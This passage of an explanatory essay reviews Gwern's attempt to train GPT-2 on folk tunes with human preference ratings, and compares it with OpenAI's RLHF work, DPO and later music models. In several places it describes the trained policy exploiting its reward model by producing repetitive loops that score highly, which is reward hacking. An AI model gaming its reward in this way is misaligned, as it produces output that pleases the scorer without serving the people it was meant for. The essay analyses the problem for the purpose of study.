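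Gwern himself came to a similar view in a 2020 online discussion of the OpenAI paper. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the reward model and the reinforcement learning are nearly separate parts of the method, and that Gwern's unstable training runs could have happened even with a good reward model. Gwern disagreed. He thought the reward model had failed to learn the subtle aesthetics he was rating for, so PPO had no real signal to learn from, and that OpenAI had succeeded because larger models learn more from each rating.

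Stiennon and colleagues had also put much more work into their labels. They trained the labelers, answered their questions and gave them regular feedback. The labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Gwern didn't think label quality was his problem, since nobody was better placed to say which tunes he liked. Because he was both rater and researcher, there could be no mismatch between the two, but he could still have been inconsistent. He doesn't report checking how often he would have made the same choice twice.

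The reward model was at least partly at fault, because it scored the loops highly. But Stiennon and colleagues also fixed a weakness in the reinforcement learning. In the 2019 code, which Gwern used, the policy and the value head share one network, so learning to estimate future reward can damage the policy's ability to write. The researchers gave the value estimates a separate network to prevent that damage early in training.

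A simple test could have distinguished between the two explanations. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) evaluated reward models without PPO, by sampling 500 responses from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. Gwern could have picked tunes from the untuned folk model in the same way and compared them blind with random ones. If the picked tunes had won clearly, the reward model would have been good enough and PPO would have been the problem. The rarest loops would hardly ever have turned up among 500 samples, so the result would have depended mostly on how well the reward model ranked ordinary tunes.

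### Comparing unrelated tunes

OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same opening, but Gwern compared whole tunes that might differ in key, meter, rhythm and melody, so each choice revealed little about which difference had mattered. He likened this to running an experiment on random people instead of identical twins. Twins differ in fewer ways, so an experiment needs far fewer of them to detect an effect.

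Gwern had avoided shared openings because unrelated pairs were easier to program, and because it was unclear where to get openings when the goal was to write tunes from scratch. In hindsight, he suggested taking them from real music. The policy would first add one note to an existing tune, then two, then three, until it no longer needed the opening.

Sun and colleagues found the opposite of what the twin comparison predicts. They used a large reward model as a simulated annotator, which was more likely to choose wrongly when two responses were close in quality, as responses to the same prompt often are. If the annotator's reliability stays the same, about 67.5% of the labels are correct when the quality of the responses has a variance of 1, and 77.8% are correct when the variance is 4. Pairing responses to different prompts widens the spread in quality and so yields more correct labels.

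In their experiments, with 40,000 comparisons and language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models. The advantage was greatest when responses to the same prompt were similar and mostly disappeared when they differed clearly. People also find similar responses harder to compare. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on two varied samples from one tuned policy, but about 80% of the time when one summary came from an untuned model and the other from a person.

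The twin comparison also has a weakness. Twins help researchers because they share many of the factors that make people different, most of which are unmeasured. A reward model, however, receives the entire tune and can in principle learn from every difference. Gwern's argument is stronger for a small reward model that cannot represent much of what a listener responds to. The differences it misses act as noise, and a shared opening would remove some of it. Sun and colleagues worked with much larger models, so their results do not settle the question for GPT-2.

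### Untuned settings

Gwern chose his settings by experience and intuition, and wondered afterward whether the reward model's learning rate had been too high or too low. The reward model usually took less than an hour to train, so he could have done a few hundred test runs in the three months.

Stiennon and colleagues did run such a search, trying at least seven learning rates for each reward model. They also tried three to ten random seeds, because the data order and the final layer's starting values affected the result. Even seven learning rates with ten seeds each would have taken Gwern under three days of computing.

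However, tuning may not be essential. When Hugging Face engineers and colleagues reproduced the summarization work in 2024, they used one learning rate for every stage and model size, without searching for the best value. Their models still improved with size, and those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. But they started from a recipe known to work on the same task, while Gwern was adapting one to a new kind of text, much longer samples and tiny batches.

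### Improving the tune directly

Gwern's first redesign removes the policy. PPO treats the reward model as a black box, using only the score for each tune and no information about how the tune should change. But the reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the score. Gwern proposed keeping the network fixed and using this information to adjust the text, the reverse of what training normally does.

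The smallest GPT-2 represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, so a tune of 256 tokens becomes a grid E of about 197,000 numbers. Each step of gradient ascent changes all of them slightly in the direction that raises the score:

E ← E + η · ∇r(E)

where η is the step size and ∇r(E) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each number. After many steps, the program converts the vectors back into tokens. If this was too slow for everyday use, Gwern suggested training an ordinary language model on the improved tunes.

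He expected gradient ascent to help most with finding exploits. A PPO run trains one policy, which tends to settle on one bad tune. Gradient ascent could start from, say, 11 random sequences and improve each separately, so it would probably produce several different bad tunes. He could then rate them all before the next round instead of waiting a day or two for each. It is doubtful that this would have been enough, because a reward model too small to learn that repetition is bad in general might need a very long list of bad tunes.

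A more serious problem for writing good music is that nothing in the proposal's formula keeps the sequence close to real tunes, so it loses the imperfect protection that the KL penalty gave. Gwern cites a related method from Uber, PPLM, that partly addresses this by raising both a target score and the language model's own probability of the text, which keeps the English sensible.

Converting the result back into text is also difficult. The adjusted vectors usually lie between those of real tokens, and replacing each with its nearest token can change the score completely. Gwern notes that similar attempts with the language models BERT and T5 had this problem. One workaround, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, scores a sequence of real tokens but calculates the gradient as if the choice among tokens were continuous. He mentions that this seemed to work in a 2023 experiment with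 a small GPT model. The estimator solves the conversion problem, but a sequence of real tokens can still exploit the reward model.

### Ranking every tune

In the second redesign, Gwern would first fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons, which gives each tune a quality score, and then train the reward model to predict that score from the tune alone. He suspected that a reward model trained on pairs might learn only to tell the two tunes in each pair apart, and that its preferences might be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

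OpenAI's reward model could not have circular preferences, because it already gave each sample a single score. If tune A scores above B and B above C, A scores above C. The model could still have memorized its training pairs, but larger reward models do generalize beyond theirs. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models only on Reddit summaries, yet the largest one they tested on news summaries agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labelers agreed with each other.

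Gwern's proposal adds a global ranking, overlapping comparisons, and a deliberate choice of which tunes to compare. His data would not have supported a ranking, because his script used each tune only once. A tune that has won its only comparison gets an infinite score under the classical Bradley–Terry model, since a higher score always fits the data better.

Gwern planned to avoid this with a Bayesian version, which initially assumes that most scores are near zero. If that assumption is a normal distribution with variance 1, the most probable score is about +0.34 for every winner and −0.34 for every loser. The ranking then has only two levels, and a network trained on it would essentially learn to predict whether a tune won. He suggested adding the reward model's estimates to separate the tunes further, but these contain no new information about his taste.

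Sun and colleagues tested a classifier of this sort, which looks at a single response and predicts whether it won its comparison. It did better than a Bradley–Terry reward model when annotators often chose wrongly, but worse when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Gwern's quick choices were probably noisy enough that the classifier would have done better.

They also proved that a neural network can learn from items compared only once. The network learns how scores depend on features that many tunes share, rather than estimating each tune's score separately. As the number of comparisons grows, its scores approach the true ones, apart from a constant added to all of them. The proof assumes that quality varies smoothly with the features, and the guaranteed rate of improvement is slower when there are more features. The result explains why OpenAI's approach can work, but the guarantee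 is weak for 7,429 ratings and vectors of 768 numbers.

A real ranking would have needed many more comparisons per tune. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on marking schoolwork in which about ten comparisons per item were generally enough. Each comparison covers two items, so at that rate Gwern's hand ratings could have ranked about 1,500 tunes, but he had used them on nearly 15,000. Ranking all of those would have taken about 74,000 comparisons, and ranking only a tenth of them would have given the reward model far less variety to learn from.

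Choosing the pairs carefully looks more useful. Gwern suggested asking about the tunes with the most uncertain scores, or repeatedly testing the apparent best tune against a plausible rival. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, started from a standard formula for how much a comparison contributes to a simple reward model. The contribution grows with the difference between the two items' features, and it is proportional to

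p · (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the first item wins. This factor is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The best pairs are therefore different in content but close in quality.

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, and two based on classical experimental design gave strong and stable results. Both need only the features in the reward model's last layer, so Gwern could have used them without building a global ranking. They treat that layer as a simple linear model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, cautions that the quality of such approximations for deep networks has not been fully studied.

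### Putting the ranking into the text

Gwern's third proposal, which he later added to his page, removes the reward model and borrows from the Decision Transformer. That method trains an ordinary sequence model on records of past behavior, each with its reward written at the start. To get good behavior, the user prompts the model with a high reward and lets it continue.

Gwern proposed writing people's choices into the training text as numbered lists, from best to worst. In his text adventure example, a talking frog asks for a kiss. The first option is to agree, and the last is a string of gibberish. After training on many such lists, the model should write a good option whenever the prompt ends in "1." The model could also rank existing options by calculating which order is most probable.

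This kind of training would not use PPO or a policy that searches for high scores, so it would not search for loops. But the idea is close to the "5 stars" prompt that Gwern had doubted in 2019. He acknowledges that nobody knew how many ratings a small model would need, and that models below a certain size might not learn it at all.

His folk-tune ratings would also have suited it poorly. Each list would contain only two unrelated tunes, so "1" would mean only the better of the pair, and both could be bad. Training only on the winners would be worse still. If the two samples are at the 10th and 12th percentiles of human quality, the model learns to write at the 12th percentile, even if it could already do better.

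### Direct Preference Optimization

The simplification that caught on was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the formula for the best possible policy under the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) + constant

so a policy's own probabilities imply a reward for every tune. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant. For a chosen tune c and a rejected tune d, the loss, which Hugging Face also gives, is

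−log σ( β log( π(c)/ρ(c) ) − β log( π(d)/ρ(d) ) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen tune by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The implied rewards differ by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that the listener prefers the chosen tune. Training increases that probability directly.

For responses to different prompts the constants differ and don't cancel. Gwern's tunes had no real prompt, so his unrelated pairs would have worked.

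DPO would have suited Gwern's hardware. PPO typically needs three or four models in memory and generates new samples throughout training, while DPO needs only the policy and the reference model and trains on stored pairs. DPO also has no value head and no separate score that could be read from the wrong token. Like Gwern's third proposal, it trains a single model on existing data, but it uses the pairs as they are and lowers the probability of the losing sample relative to the winning one.

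It would not have given him more information about his taste, though, and it isn't clearly better than PPO when PPO works. In 2024, Sun and colleagues cited evidence that methods with an explicit reward model do better, and noted that such a model can also be used later to select the best of many samples.

### Preference learning in later music models

Stiennon and colleagues had listed music among the possible uses of their method. In 2024, Google researchers presented MusicRL, a version of the company's text-to-music model MusicLM. They tuned it on 300,000 pairwise choices by users of a public version of MusicLM, about 40 times as many as Gwern's hand ratings. Human raters preferred the tuned model to the original. Gwern had considered this kind of crowdsourcing, and the result fits his view that he had too few ratings. But MusicLM was also far more capable than the smallest GPT-2 and produced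 audio instead of notation, so the result doesn't show that more ratings alone would have made his experiment succeed.

NotaGen, released in 2025, is closer to what Gwern built. It writes classical sheet music in ABC notation. Its developers trained it first on 1.6 million pieces, nearly eight times as many as in Gwern's enlarged collection, and then on about 9,000 classical works. For the last stage they used DPO without human ratings. A second model, CLaMP 2, measured how closely NotaGen's pieces resembled real ones, and the developers used its scores to label pieces as chosen or rejected.

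Gwern had proposed something similar as a first stage for the reward model. He would have used weak programs to generate a million fake tunes, marked each as worse than a real one, and saved his own ratings for finer distinctions. NotaGen shows that automatic comparisons can help a model that writes ABC notation. But they train it to resemble existing music, which Gwern's folk model could already do fairly well. He wanted it to learn which of two plausible tunes he would rather hear.
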